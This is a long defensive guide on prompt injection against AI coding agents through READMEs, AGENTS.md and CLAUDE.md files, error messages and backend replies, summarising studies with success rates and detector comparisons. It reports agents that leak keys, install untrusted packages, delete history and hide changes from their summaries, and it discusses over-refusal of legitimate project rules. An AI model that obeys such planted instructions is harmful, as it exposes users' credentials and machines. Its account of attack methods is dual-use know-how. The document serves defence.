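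The main experiments used a commercially available agent, Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached their server, which happened in up to 85% of runs. Results changed little with the programming language or the step's position in the file, but they did depend on what the step involved. In tests of seven runs each, the agent carried out some kinds of step once and others all seven times.

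A separate experiment tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a Google Gemini model, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20b, in a simulation. Each model read 150 of the READMEs in a simple agent program that offered several functions, some of which would have leaked private data had they been real. The models called one of these in 46% to 79% of runs. These rates aren't comparable with the 85%, because getting a model to call a simulated function is easier than getting it to complete a transfer from a real computer.

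Kao and colleagues also tried three other agent programs. All three attempted the harmful step, but none completed it. One of them, OpenDevin, issued the correct command to send the file, but its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. The model had failed in the same way as the others, and the sandbox prevented the damage.

The 85% figure describes one agent from early 2025 and is not an estimate for current agents. Newer models have replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and vendors have trained several generations since then to resist planted instructions. The result still shows that an attacker can succeed with an ordinary README, without access to the user's computer or the model.

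### Why reading the text is not enough

People did no better at noticing the added step. Kao and colleagues asked 15 people at a European university, most of them from technical fields, to review three READMEs each and point out anything unclear or in need of revision. Nobody identified the harmful step. In 24 of the 45 reviews, the reader did not comment on the added text. In 18, the reader criticised only grammar or phrasing, and in three, the reader had a vague sense that something was inappropriate.

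The researchers avoided mentioning security to learn what people notice in everyday reading. Someone looking for an attack might well find it. The sample of fifteen is also small: if 18% of such readers would spot the step, a group this size would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. But a developer who skims a README before starting an agent reads it much as these participants did, and shouldn't count on noticing an attack.

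Automatic detectors had different problems. Kao and colleagues tested 12 scanners from the security product LLM Guard, which they describe as rule-based. They also gave six language models the README and a short question about whether it was safe.

| Detector | Original files flagged (false positives) | Altered files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymize scanner | 90% | 100% |
| BanCode scanner | 90% | 90% |
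| BanSubstrings scanner | 70% | 100% |
| PromptInjection scanner | 30% | 30% |
| Eight other scanners | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% |

The scanners that caught the altered files also flagged most of the original ones, so their alarms barely helped distinguish the two. Legitimate installation guides are full of the shell commands, file paths and download addresses that such scanners look for. With its default settings, BanSubstrings flags words like "test" and "hello". The scanner made for prompt injection flagged the same share of altered and original files.

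A harmful step can look the same as a legitimate one. For example, a deployment guide may legitimately include a command that copies a file to a remote server. Whether the command is harmful depends on who runs the server, what is in the file and whether the user wanted to deploy anything, and the instruction itself doesn't include this information. Kao and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of step are indistinguishable in meaning, and that a better detector wouldn't change this.

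Their own tests gave somewhat more encouraging results. GPT-4o and o3 flagged nine in ten altered files and no original ones, so something in the files made the step detectable, probably its effect on private data. GPT-4o also did better as a reviewer than as an agent. In the simulation, where it was carrying out an installation, it called a leaking function in at least 46% of runs. The two tests differed in other ways, but a separate model call that only judges safety seems worth having.

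Such a check isn't enough by itself, though. The published rates are rounded to the nearest tenth, so a reported zero could mean false alarms on almost one harmless README in 20. The original files probably also contained few legitimate steps that send local files anywhere, and those steps are the hard ones to judge. The models did much worse when the harmful step was outside the README, so an operator who uses such a check needs to apply it to every page the agent opens.

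### Checks before running a documented step

A better approach is to examine what a step would do on this machine, for this user. Published guidance covers four questions, though no single source has all of them. OpenAI's Model Spec covers whether an instruction serves the user's request and how easily the agent could undo its effects. Kao and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny for steps that contact remote systems, send files or run shell commands. They also want the agent to show the user sensitive actions before taking them, especially sending local files. They did not test these measures. Because nearly every setup step runs a shell command, it is more useful to ask where a step connects and what data it sends.

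The table applies the four checks to three steps that a README written in good faith might contain. The user has asked the agent to set up the project and make a failing test pass.

| Check | Install the packages in the dependency file | Copy the sample settings file to a new file | Connect to a hosted test database with the user's own access key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance: does the request need it? | Yes, the tests can't run without them | Yes, the program reads the new file when it starts | Perhaps, if the failing test uses the database |
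| Destination: what does it contact? | The usual public package registry | Nothing outside the computer | A server that someone else runs |
| Data: what does it read, change or send? | Sends package names and adds files to the project's environment | Copies sample values | Sends a credential |
| Reversibility: can the agent undo it? | Mostly, by deleting the environment | Yes, if no settings file existed before | No, though the user can cancel the key afterwards |
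| Decision | Run it | Run it, after checking for an existing file | Ask the user |

The answers for the packages assume that the packages aren't malicious. The agent can't verify this from the README, so changes to dependency files need a separate review.

In the third case, the agent should find out whether the failing test uses the database. If it doesn't, the agent can skip the step and mention this at the end. If it does, the agent should tell the user which key the step would send and to which address, and offer to use a local database instead if the project supports one. Quoting the README passage and asking for permission would be much less helpful, because the participants in the user study read such passages without noticing anything wrong.

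To judge whether a setup step is relevant, the agent has to read enough of the project to know what the step is for, and it will sometimes be wrong. If it skips a necessary step because the step looks unrelated, it may not find out until several commands later, as with the wrong version of Node.

Checking the destination takes little effort if the operator keeps a list of approved addresses, such as the main package registries. But somebody has to maintain the list, and it will delay legitimate projects that host their files elsewhere. An approved address also shows only where a file comes from, not whether it is safe, because anyone can publish a package on a public registry.

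Finding out what data a step touches takes longer, because a single line in a README may start a script of several hundred lines. The agent has to read the script before running it, which also uses tokens, and the script may download something the agent hasn't seen.

Li and colleagues built a harness that makes setup steps easier to reverse. It divides a setup into stages, runs them in an isolated container and saves a snapshot after each stage that works. On SetupBench it averaged 21.2 minutes and $0.31 per task and succeeded on 90.7% of tasks. A version that ran and repaired one command at a time averaged 5.3 minutes and $0.17 per task but succeeded on 77.8%. Returning to an earlier snapshot and repeating the later stages took 10 to 38 minutes on three of the benchmarks. The snapshots seem worth the extra time for recovering from ordinary mistakes, which is what the researchers designed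 them for. But restoring a snapshot can't retrieve a private file that has left the machine, so the agent needs to check what data a step sends, and where, before running it.

Questions interrupt the user, so the agent should run the two ordinary steps in the table without asking. If an automated pipeline has no user to ask, the operator has to decide in advance how the agent handles steps like the third. When a step sends credentials or private files, the safer default is to skip it, complete whatever doesn't depend on it and report that it was skipped, even though this will leave some legitimate projects only partly set up.

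## Loading instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md

The harness loads an instruction file before the model writes anything, whereas the model decides whether to open a README. Whoever runs the agent therefore has to assess the instruction file before the session starts. Anthropic explains that Claude Code gives the model the content of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt. Codex also uses the user role for AGENTS.md. A stranger's file can therefore have the same role as the developer's request, although under OpenAI's Model Spec such files should have only the authority that the request implies.

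### How three agents find the files

Codex builds its list of instruction files once, at the start of a session. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it first reads a personal file from its own settings folder, which applies to every project. It then searches from the project's top folder, usually the root of the Git repository, down to the folder where the developer started the session, and stops there. It takes at most one file from each folder: AGENTS.override.md if there is one, otherwise AGENTS.md, otherwise a file with an alternative name that the user has configured. If it can't find the project's top folder, it checks only the current folder.

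Claude Code searches further, loading every CLAUDE.md in the starting folder and all the folders above it, even those outside the project. It loads files from lower folders only when Claude reads or edits something there. By default it reads AGENTS.md only if neither the starting folder nor any folder above it has a CLAUDE.md. The user's personal CLAUDE.md and any that an organisation has installed for everyone don't count for this check and load either way. An instruction file can also import other files, which can import more, up to four levels deep.

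GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which works in the background, reads the most formats. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) lists AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and two GitHub formats. A project can have one AGENTS.md at the top level and others for particular parts, and the nearest one takes precedence.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Copilot coding agent |
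|---|---|---|---|
| Folders above the starting one | Up to the project's top folder | All of them, including those outside the project | Reads the repository's top-level file |
| Folders below the starting one | Not loaded | Loaded when Claude works on a file there | Each file applies to its part of the project |
| AGENTS.md | Yes | By default, only if no CLAUDE.md applies | Yes |
| CLAUDE.md | Only if the user adds the name | Yes | Yes |
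| Several files | Joined, nearest last | Joined, nearest last | Nearest takes precedence |

Suppose a repository has one AGENTS.md at the top level, another in a folder called payments, and no CLAUDE.md. A developer starts an agent at the top level and asks it to fix a bug in the payment code. Codex loads only the top-level file, though it would load both if the developer started it inside the payments folder. Claude Code loads the top-level file first and adds the payments file once it opens code in that folder. The same request can therefore run under different rules, depending on the agent and the folder where it starts.

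### Which instruction takes precedence

When two loaded files conflict, Codex and Claude Code mostly leave the model to resolve it. OpenAI says that nearer files override earlier guidance "because they appear later in the combined prompt". Anthropic uses the same order but warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, models often misapplied explicit rankings, so it seems safer to plan around Anthropic's warning.

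Codex enforces one kind of precedence. If a folder contains AGENTS.override.md, the harness leaves out that folder's AGENTS.md, so the model never receives it. Someone who reviews only AGENTS.md files could approve text that Codex ignores and miss the text it uses.

Size limits also remove instructions. Codex stops adding files once they reach a combined 32 KiB, unless the user raises the limit. It starts at the top of the project, so it drops the files closest to the developer's work. In OpenAI's sample project, the closest file contains the rule against replacing access keys without telling the security team. Claude Code loads the starting folder's file in full up to 4 MiB, but it cuts off long files from lower folders and adds an instruction to read the rest. Claude doesn't see the later rules until it does so.

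An operator can check which files the agent loaded. Codex keeps a session log. Claude Code has a command that lists the files loaded at the start, and it can also record each file loaded later. A log is better evidence than the model's answer when asked about its instructions. When Claude Code condenses a conversation that has grown too long, it rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and picks up any edits made since the session began.

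Claude Code also loads notes that Claude wrote in earlier sessions on the same project. The harness stores them outside the repository, so a review of the project's files won't include them. They are plain text files that the user can read, edit or delete.

Anthropic calls all these files, including the one an organisation installs for all its developers, "context, not enforced configuration". It tells organisations to use the harness's permission settings for anything that must hold regardless of what the model decides.

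### What trusting a folder permits

Many agents ask whether the user trusts a folder before they work in it normally. The answer mainly determines whether the project's configuration may take effect, although the question seems to cover everything in the folder. Google Cloud distinguishes files that can execute code from files that give the model instructions. A configuration file can start a program without the model, whereas AGENTS.md can only influence what the model does.

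Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) looked at the time between a developer's decision to trust a repository and their first request. In Datadog's tests, both Codex and Claude Code could run code from the repository during that time, without any model output or approved shell command. In Codex, the project's configuration could start a local program that was supposed to provide extra tools. In Claude Code, the project could change settings that affect which programs run at startup.

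Codex already has a second check for hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session. Since version 0.129.0, Codex has skipped a project's hook until the user reviews its definition, and a changed definition needs another review. The check doesn't cover the contents of a script that the hook runs. It also didn't stop the program in Datadog's test, because the project started it without a hook.

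Claude Code has no equivalent review for hooks, but if a project's CLAUDE.md imports a file from outside the working folder, Claude Code lists that file and waits for approval. This protects the user from imports that other people have added to a shared project. The approval step doesn't cover the instructions in the main file.

A README may not trigger a trust prompt. The Hacker News (2026) reported a demonstration in which an agent, asked to test a project's security, followed the README and ran a harmful program. Configuration files used in earlier attacks had triggered Claude Code's folder warning, but the README triggered neither that warning nor a request for approval. In the previous six months, Anthropic had released three patches for attacks through configuration files, but none applied to attacks through a README.

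Datadog recommends treating the decision to trust a project like a decision to run its setup script. For an unfamiliar repository, that means using a disposable environment without important passwords or keys. This is hard for someone who opens several new projects a day, but reviewing the files is a weak substitute because an attacker needs only one setting that the reviewer misses. Datadog lists at least eight places where a project can influence which code runs, including editor tasks and container settings, and a reviewer would have to check them all.

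The trust decision is also much coarser than the vendors' rules on authority. It is a single yes or no for the folder, so a developer can't accept a stranger's code style while rejecting the stranger's startup programs.

### The planted file in a Downloads folder

An instruction file can also reach an agent outside any project. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that a coding agent on a customer's computer had tried to install function-color, a package known to be malicious. The agent was running in the Downloads folder, and the instruction came from an AGENTS.md file there. The company's monitoring software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran.

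Nobody at the customer had knowingly put the file there, and Forever couldn't establish how it had arrived. Forever showed that a web page can save a file with a chosen name and content to this folder without a click, but this establishes only that the file could have arrived that way. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports tests by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a download notice, while Brave asked for approval.

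The loading rules explain why the agent read the file. A Downloads folder usually isn't a project, so Codex finds no top folder and instead checks the current folder and loads any AGENTS.md there. This is convenient for someone starting a new project in an empty folder, but it relies on the user having put the file there or at least knowing about it, which isn't the case in Downloads.

Forever then ran the customer's file in an isolated virtual machine. David reports that Codex carried out the planted instructions in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless program in place of the malicious package, and Forever ran the real package once. The instructions also changed Codex's computer-wide settings, so the effect would have continued in later sessions in other folders.

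For Claude Code, Forever wrote a CLAUDE.md file designed to expose the user's login token, and it did so in about half of the tests. Forever concluded that Claude was harder to fool. That may be right, but the two tests used different files with different aims, so the success rates don't show how much harder.

Forever also reported that about half of its customers had started agents in the Downloads folder. VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that Forever counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions there. Each customer is a company, so it counts even if only one employee did this. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, as KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out, and its customers probably use agents more than most companies do. Gal Weizman, one of the researchers, told BleepingComputer that people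 start an agent in Downloads to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just saved.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. OpenAI took a comparable view of a case NVIDIA reported to it. NVIDIA's researchers showed that a compromised package could write an AGENTS.md file that led Codex to make an unwanted code change and omit it from its summary. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly raise the risk beyond that already posed by a compromised package.

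That reply is reasonable for NVIDIA's case, since the attacker's code was already running on the computer. It fits the Downloads case less well, because there the attacker only needed to get a text file into a folder. A design that works as intended can also be changed. Claude Code already asks before it imports a file from outside a project, so a harness can treat instruction files differently depending on where they come from.

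### Malicious instruction files in repositories

Attackers have also placed such files in public repositories. In the last week of October 2026, the security company JFrog reported 42 repositories with malicious AGENTS.md files (Alfred and Bob, 2026, *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files*). Hundreds of thousands of repositories have an AGENTS.md, so these 42 are a tiny share. A developer who picks well-known projects is unlikely to come across a malicious file by chance.

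However, attackers can send developers to a particular repository. Datadog cites Microsoft's description of a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects. The average across GitHub is of little use to someone who receives a repository as part of a job interview.

A familiar repository name also doesn't guarantee that the latest agent files come from the project's maintainers. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes an attack on 3 June 2026 in which malware reached the repository of mantine-datatable, a well-known component for displaying tables, and four related repositories. A change that looked like a routine dependency update added a program and configured five developer tools, including a coding agent, to run it automatically. The damage came from this configuration rather than from an instruction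 to the model.

A year before these cases, *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured the risk from instruction files in two coding editors, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. The researchers built a test system called AIShellJack, with 314 attacks covering 70 known techniques, and planted the attacks in outside resources such as shared files of coding rules. In the most vulnerable configuration, the editor ran the attacker's commands in 84% of tests. All the models tested have since had several successors. Forever's results for Codex are more recent and no lower, but they come from a single file.

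### Whether a malicious file makes the code less secure

An attacker might also want the agent to write insecure code rather than run a command. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested this in October 2026. "Memory file" is the paper's term for files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md.

The researchers chose 36 tasks from a benchmark of real C and C++ projects, three for each of 12 types of security weakness. In each task, the agent had to fill in a missing piece of code. For each type of weakness, the researchers wrote two instruction files that presented leaving out safety checks as good engineering, one worded as a recommendation and the other as a requirement. Each agent did each task three times, once without an instruction file and once with each of the two files.

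They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the agent program OpenCode with two open models, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They counted code as secure if an input that had crashed the original program no longer caused the fault. They also ran the project's own tests to check that the code worked.

The files changed the share of secure solutions by between −8 and +6 percentage points. Four of the six changes were improvements. Between 80% and 92% of solutions passed the project's tests, with or without a file, and the changes in pass rate also followed no clear pattern. In 30 of 204 comparisons between a run with the file and a run without it, only one solution was secure, and each kind of run produced the secure solution 15 times.

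This is what chance would produce if the files had no effect. Santos de Moura and colleagues write that the malicious file affects the code, but these results don't show this. The study can't show that the files are harmless either. With one attempt per task, the researchers couldn't distinguish a change of fewer than six tasks from chance, so they could have missed the effect of a file that made one solution in eight insecure.

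The result may differ from the Downloads case because the instructions were of different kinds. Forever's file contained an instruction to make a specific installation, which Codex either did or didn't do. Advice to leave out checks has to influence many small decisions while the model writes code, and the model may keep a check out of habit or because the surrounding code has one. The agents and models also differed, so this is only a possible explanation.

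The study has clearer results on what agents tell the developer. Claude Code named the instruction file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it said it had left out certain checks because of an instruction in CLAUDE.md, and warned that a malformed input could still cause a fault. A developer who read that message would know what to fix. The two models in OpenCode rarely mentioned the file in their final messages, even when they had discussed it in their reasoning.

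In 18 sessions, the model described the file as an attack in its reasoning, but this suspicion didn't protect the code. Compared with the run without a file, three of these sessions lost a secure solution and two gained one. The model mentioned the file to the developer in only four of the 18. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend that agents report such suspicions in the final message and that developers review instruction files as carefully as code. They also recommend security tests, since code that passes a project's ordinary tests can still be insecure.

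### Instruction files that expose unreviewed contributions

Some unusual instructions protect the project from AI-written changes that the sender hasn't read. Open-source maintainers receive many of these, and checking them takes much longer than producing them. Churchill (2026), in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys*, describes how two large Linux projects use AGENTS.md to find such changes.

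NetworkManager, which handles network connections, asks agents to include a certain rare word in every commit message, review reply or other message to the project. Josephine Pfeiffer, a maintainer, added the rule, and an automated check searches submissions for the word. In systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, an agent that changes any source file must add a note at the top of the README. A person is supposed to remove the note by hand to confirm that they have reviewed the change. If the note is still there when the change arrives, nobody has reviewed it.

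Neither project bans AI contributions. The rare word in a message is strong evidence that an agent wrote it, stronger than software that guesses from writing style can provide. But the rules identify only agents that load and follow the file, so the word's absence doesn't prove that a person wrote the message.

These rules are hard for an agent that looks for suspicious instructions, because a demand to put an unexplained word in every message has nothing to do with the user's task and looks much like a planted instruction. Researchers call it over-refusal when an agent ignores a legitimate rule like this one because it resembles an attack. The agent can reasonably infer that a user who wants to contribute to NetworkManager accepts the project's conditions. Following the rule also does little harm, and the agent can mention it to the user.

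The case is weaker for a user who doesn't intend to submit anything. Someone who modifies systemd for their own computer gains nothing from a note in the README, but the rule applies to every change to a source file. The agent could leave the note out for such a user, or ask if it doesn't know what the user plans to do with the change.

### Checks before a session starts

Much of the published advice covers decisions an operator must make before the model reads anything. The checks below are in the order the files take effect.

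The folder where an agent starts determines which instruction files load. David advises against starting an agent in Downloads or any other folder the user doesn't control. Claude Code also searches all the folders above the starting folder, so in a project unpacked inside Downloads, it can load a CLAUDE.md from Downloads itself. Moving the project to a folder used only for development prevents this. An exclusion setting does too, but only if the user knows about the unwanted file.

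Next, the operator should check Git's history to see who committed the instruction file and when. If the file has no history, like the one in Downloads, the operator should read all of it before the agent loads it. If an unfamiliar account changed the file recently, the operator should read that change. A familiar account is only moderately reassuring, because an attacker may have taken it over and maintainers often commit text that a program or an agent wrote. NVIDIA also recommends protecting the file against unexpected changes and pinning exact package versions, since a package can write an instruction file during installation.

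A scan can help decide which files to read. Alfred and Bob run one on 43 repositories for an agent that works unattended with real access keys. The scan stores the approved version of each instruction and hook file and examines only new or changed ones. It caught all ten of the team's malicious test files and flagged 3 of 116 genuine files. The team based the test files on the same known attacks as the scanner, so this result is weak evidence that the scan would catch new ones. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that it might miss malicious instructions in ordinary language and would accept a file that was already malicious at the first run.

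Many projects keep copies of other people's code, known as vendored code, in subfolders, and these copies can include their own instruction files. Codex loads such a file only if the session starts in or below its folder. Claude Code loads a vendored CLAUDE.md when Claude first reads other code in that folder, perhaps an hour into the task. It treats a vendored AGENTS.md the same way if no CLAUDE.md applies to the main project. These instructions were written for contributors to the original code, so even well-intentioned ones may be wrong for the project that copied it. Operators can use Claude Code's exclusion setting to skip these folders, but they have to set it before the session.

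Finally, the operator has to know whether anyone will be there to answer questions. Claude Code prompts the user about outside imports in an interactive session, but an agent that runs on a schedule has nobody to answer, so the operator has to decide in advance. Alfred and Bob's scanner can run on a freshly downloaded repository and return an error before the agent reads it, which lets an automated pipeline stop. Datadog's advice about disposable environments is particularly relevant for an unattended agent on unfamiliar code, since no one will notice a strange installation as it happens.

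### The cost of refusing to load

An operator can avoid most of this work by not loading instruction files from repositories. In Claude Code, a setting limits the agent to the organisation's own instructions. The harness ignores that setting when it appears in the project's files, so a repository can't override it.

Skipping instruction files seems to reduce the number of solved tasks only slightly on average, since Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear benefit from developers' files on tasks that needed no setup. But maintainers want more than passing tests. Without a project's instructions, an agent may produce a correct change in the wrong style, or run a 20-minute test suite when a shorter one would do. It would also miss the rules of NetworkManager and systemd, so its user might unknowingly break a project's conditions for contributions.

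About a quarter of the popular repositories in Zarzycki's survey have an instruction file, so refusing to load any of them would affect many projects. Refusing makes most sense for a short task in an unfamiliar repository, such as finding out what a program does, where local conventions hardly matter. For regular work on a project, reading one file and its history takes little effort.

The operator can also turn off automatic loading and let the agent open the file when it needs a build command or a style rule. The text then arrives as tool output and no longer carries the same label as the user's request. Churchill similarly recommends letting the agent follow harmless guidance in files from other people's repositories, but not letting those files determine what the agent is permitted to do. Without automatic loading, however, the model may never open the file, or may open it only after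 making a mistake the file was meant to prevent.

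## Acting on error messages, test failures, logs and other tool results

An operator can read an instruction file before a session starts, but error messages appear only when the agent runs something. As it works, the agent has to decide which parts of each message to act on. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, instructions in these messages have no authority by default.

### Why an agent can't ignore runtime feedback

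Debugging consists of running the software, reading how it failed, changing something and running it again. An agent that ignores test failures can't tell whether its fix worked.

Many honest messages also name a command that fixes the problem, and developers get used to running it.

In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), who work with Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, showed how an attacker can exploit this habit. In their demonstration, a developer asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The program stopped with an ordinary error that named a setup command, and Claude Code ran the command as routine error recovery. The command started a script that fetched code from outside the repository and gave the attacker control of the developer's computer.

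No file in the repository contained the malicious code, as Hall and Engelbrecht stress, but the script did contain the line that ran whatever it fetched. An agent that read the script first could have seen that it was about to run code it couldn't inspect. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including other scripts and anything those scripts download. They describe a single demonstration, so it's unclear how often the attack would work.

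An attacker can put instructions in an error message without having written the program that prints it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) classifies all shell command output as untrusted input to a coding agent, because a tampered test program or a downloaded script can print instructions.

### Reporting a fault and directing the repair

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, drew a distinction that helps an agent use this output safely: a component of a software system has the authority to report its own state, but none over another developer's files, credentials or shell. A backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, can report that a request failed or that some test data is missing, but it has no authority to make a developer's agent change the permissions of a local file.

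The boundary matters most when different people control the components. For example, one team may run a backend while another team's agent tests code that uses it. Neither team can directly change the other's computers, but the agent reads text from the backend and acts with the second team's permissions, so an attacker who has taken over the backend can try to reach the second team through its agent. Fu and colleagues call this cross-boundary adversarial runtime injection (CARI). They describe it as "direct" because a running component delivers the text in reply to the agent's own call, but by the usual definition it is still indirect prompt injection, since the attacker never types anything into the victim's agent.

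An agent sometimes has to change something on the developer's side because of an error. If a server rejects an expired certificate, the repair has to happen on the developer's computer, and the agent can renew the certificate because the user wants the connection to work. But if the server's reply also includes an instruction to upload the old certificate somewhere, the agent has no reason to do that.

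A report can also be false. If a compromised service reports that a package is missing, the agent may install it even though the report contains no instructions. The agent should therefore check a report where it can, in this case by looking for the package in the project's dependency file.

### An honest error message, sentence by sentence

Python's package installer, pip, prints a helpful error when it refuses to install packages into the operating system's copy of Python. Many Linux systems rely on that copy, and installing packages there could break the system. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Externally Managed Environments* therefore tells installers to stop with an error unless they are working in a virtual environment, a separate folder with its own packages.

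The exact text depends on the Linux distribution. *Break my System, Please!* (Brennan, 2025) quotes the beginning of the Arch Linux version, and PythonSpeed's *Externally managed environments* quotes most of the Debian version. The table combines and paraphrases the two. A report is a statement of what happened or what is possible, a suggestion is a step the reader could take, and an order is a step the reader is told to take. The last column applies when the user has asked the agent to set up a project on the user's own computer.

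| Part of the message | Kind | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| This environment is externally managed | Report | Accept it as the reason for the failure |
| To install a package for the whole system, try the system's package manager | Suggestion | Decline, since only this project needs the package |
| For a package the system doesn't offer, create a virtual environment | Suggestion | Create one in the project folder |
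| Then use the Python and pip in that environment | Order | Do so, having created the environment |
| Make sure a certain system package is present | Order | Check for it, and ask before adding it |
| For a complete application, another installer may be easiest | Suggestion | Decline, since the user wants to work on the project's code |
| See a certain file for more information | Order | Read it if the error is still unclear |
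| If this seems to be a mistake, contact the distributor | Order | Leave this to the user |
| You can override the block, at the risk of breaking Python or the system | Report | Don't use the override unless the user agrees |

Most of the orders in pip's message are harmless, while the most dangerous option, the override, appears in a mildly worded statement. An agent that filtered out orders would discard the advice to use the new environment's pip and keep the override. Sorting the sentences still helps, because it separates facts about pip's state from advice that depends on what the user wants.

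The agent then has to judge each piece of advice as it would a step in a README. Creating a virtual environment serves the user's request and affects only the project folder, and the agent can delete the environment later. The override could damage the whole system. The Python Packaging User Guide says an installer should offer it to the user, leave it off by default and mark it as risky. An agent that adds the override on its own makes a decision that the guide leaves to the user. In a disposable container the risk is much smaller, and a user might reasonably permit the override there in advance.

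### How often agents obeyed a compromised component

Fu and colleagues built the same to-do list application in Python, Go, Java and Rust, and asked the agent to repair a failing integration test in each version. The researchers controlled the backend's replies. For certain failures, they planted an instruction in the reply and presented it as a recovery step.

The study tested ten harmful actions. Some exposed information, such as network settings or access keys, and others changed the developer's environment, for instance by installing an untrusted package or deleting the agent's history. All the keys and servers were harmless stand-ins. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the action, not if it just printed or explained a command.

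Five models ran in mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness, with 15 trials for each combination of model, language and action. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%. They worked least often on GPT-5.4-mini (86.3%) and most often on Gemini 2.5 Flash (99.0%). The two models specialised in programming resisted the attacks no better than the others. Success rates for the four languages differed by only 1.6 percentage points.

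The agents installed the untrusted package in all 300 trials. They were least likely to add a login key chosen by the attacker to the list of accepted keys, but still did so in 80.3% of trials.

The three thousand trials repeat ten attacks in one small application, so the results are precise about those attacks but weak evidence about others. Fu and colleagues expect the same weakness wherever agents act on replies from other people's components, but they don't claim that the rates would be the same in production, where access controls could lower them, for example. Three of the models tested, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, now have successors. The trials also assume a compromised component, and Fu and colleagues don't estimate how often developers encounter one.

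One of the ten attacks wasted money instead of stealing anything. The backend's replies led the agent to repeat a test up to 100 times, although nothing had changed between attempts. The normal task used about 6,000 tokens on average, and a successful attack used about 12 million. The harness did not limit the number of steps, and even a generous limit would have prevented most of this cost.

A compromised component can also affect everyone who uses it. When ten agents belonging to different developers worked with the same backend, an average of 8.5 to 9.9 of them carried out a planted instruction, depending on the model. In another experiment, an agent copied the planted instruction into a new test file, where it influenced the next agent. Reviewers therefore need to check test files that agents write.

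### The same text in a document, a log and a reply

Fu and colleagues also tested whether an agent's response depends on where it finds an instruction. They took three of the ten actions, wrote one text for each, and tested each text unchanged in three places: a debugging document, a log about the current failure, and the backend's reply to the agent's own failing request. The developer always told the agent to look at the relevant source, so the text always reached the model.

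| Where the text appeared | Attack success, GPT-5.4-mini | Attack success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Reply to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Each figure is based on 45 trials, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance. When the attack aimed to steal an access key, the document never worked on either model, while the reply worked in 93.3% of trials on both.

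One likely reason is that the reply arrives just when the agent is stuck and looking for a way to continue. A log entry about the same failure is also relevant, but the agent's last action didn't produce it.

The wording may also matter. In their main experiments, the researchers wrote the planted text as advice on recovering from a failure. If they did the same here, the text would have looked natural in a reply but odd in a document. Kao and colleagues wrote their harmful steps to fit a README, and an agent carried them out in up to 85% of runs. The low rates in the top row therefore don't show that documents are safe.

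A test that plants text in files can therefore badly underestimate the risk from runtime feedback. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, such a test would have found one success in 45 trials, but the same text would have succeeded 44 times as a reply.

### Results for Codex and Claude Code

Developers mostly use commercial agents rather than research harnesses, so Fu and colleagues repeated the ten attacks on the Python application with Codex and Claude Code. Both used their default settings, which in this experiment let them run commands and contact the local test services without asking for approval.

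The commercial products, Codex and Claude Code, were clearly safer than mini-swe-agent, but more than half of the attacks on each still worked. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attacks succeeded in 61.3% of trials on Codex and 84.7% on mini-swe-agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded in 58.7% on Claude Code and 98.0% on mini-swe-agent.

The averages combine very different results for different actions. Neither product changed the file permissions or added the attacker's login key in any trial. But both deleted the agent's history in every trial, and Codex installed the untrusted package in 93.3% of trials and Claude Code in 100%. Fu and colleagues caution that the zero rates don't show that the products would refuse those actions in general, so an operator shouldn't assume they will.

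The products also didn't resist the most harmful actions most strongly. Codex refused every change to file permissions but sent a private login key to a server standing in for the attacker's in 93.3% of trials. Claude Code sent the key in 60%. Leaking a private key is usually much worse than setting the wrong permissions on a folder of session records.

### Warnings and explicit restrictions

The simplest defence is to add a sentence or two to the system prompt. Fu and colleagues tried a general warning that command output, test failures and tool responses may contain misleading or unsafe instructions. They also tried a policy that restricted specific actions, including reading secrets, sending out local information, changing permissions, deleting logs and repeating a test the number of times given in a message.

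To measure the downside, they paired each attack with a legitimate request that arrived through the same failing test and, where possible, involved a similar action. For example, they paired installing an untrusted package with installing one that the project needed.

| Addition to the system prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attacks that succeeded | Claude Sonnet 4.5: legitimate requests completed | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.4-mini: legitimate requests completed |
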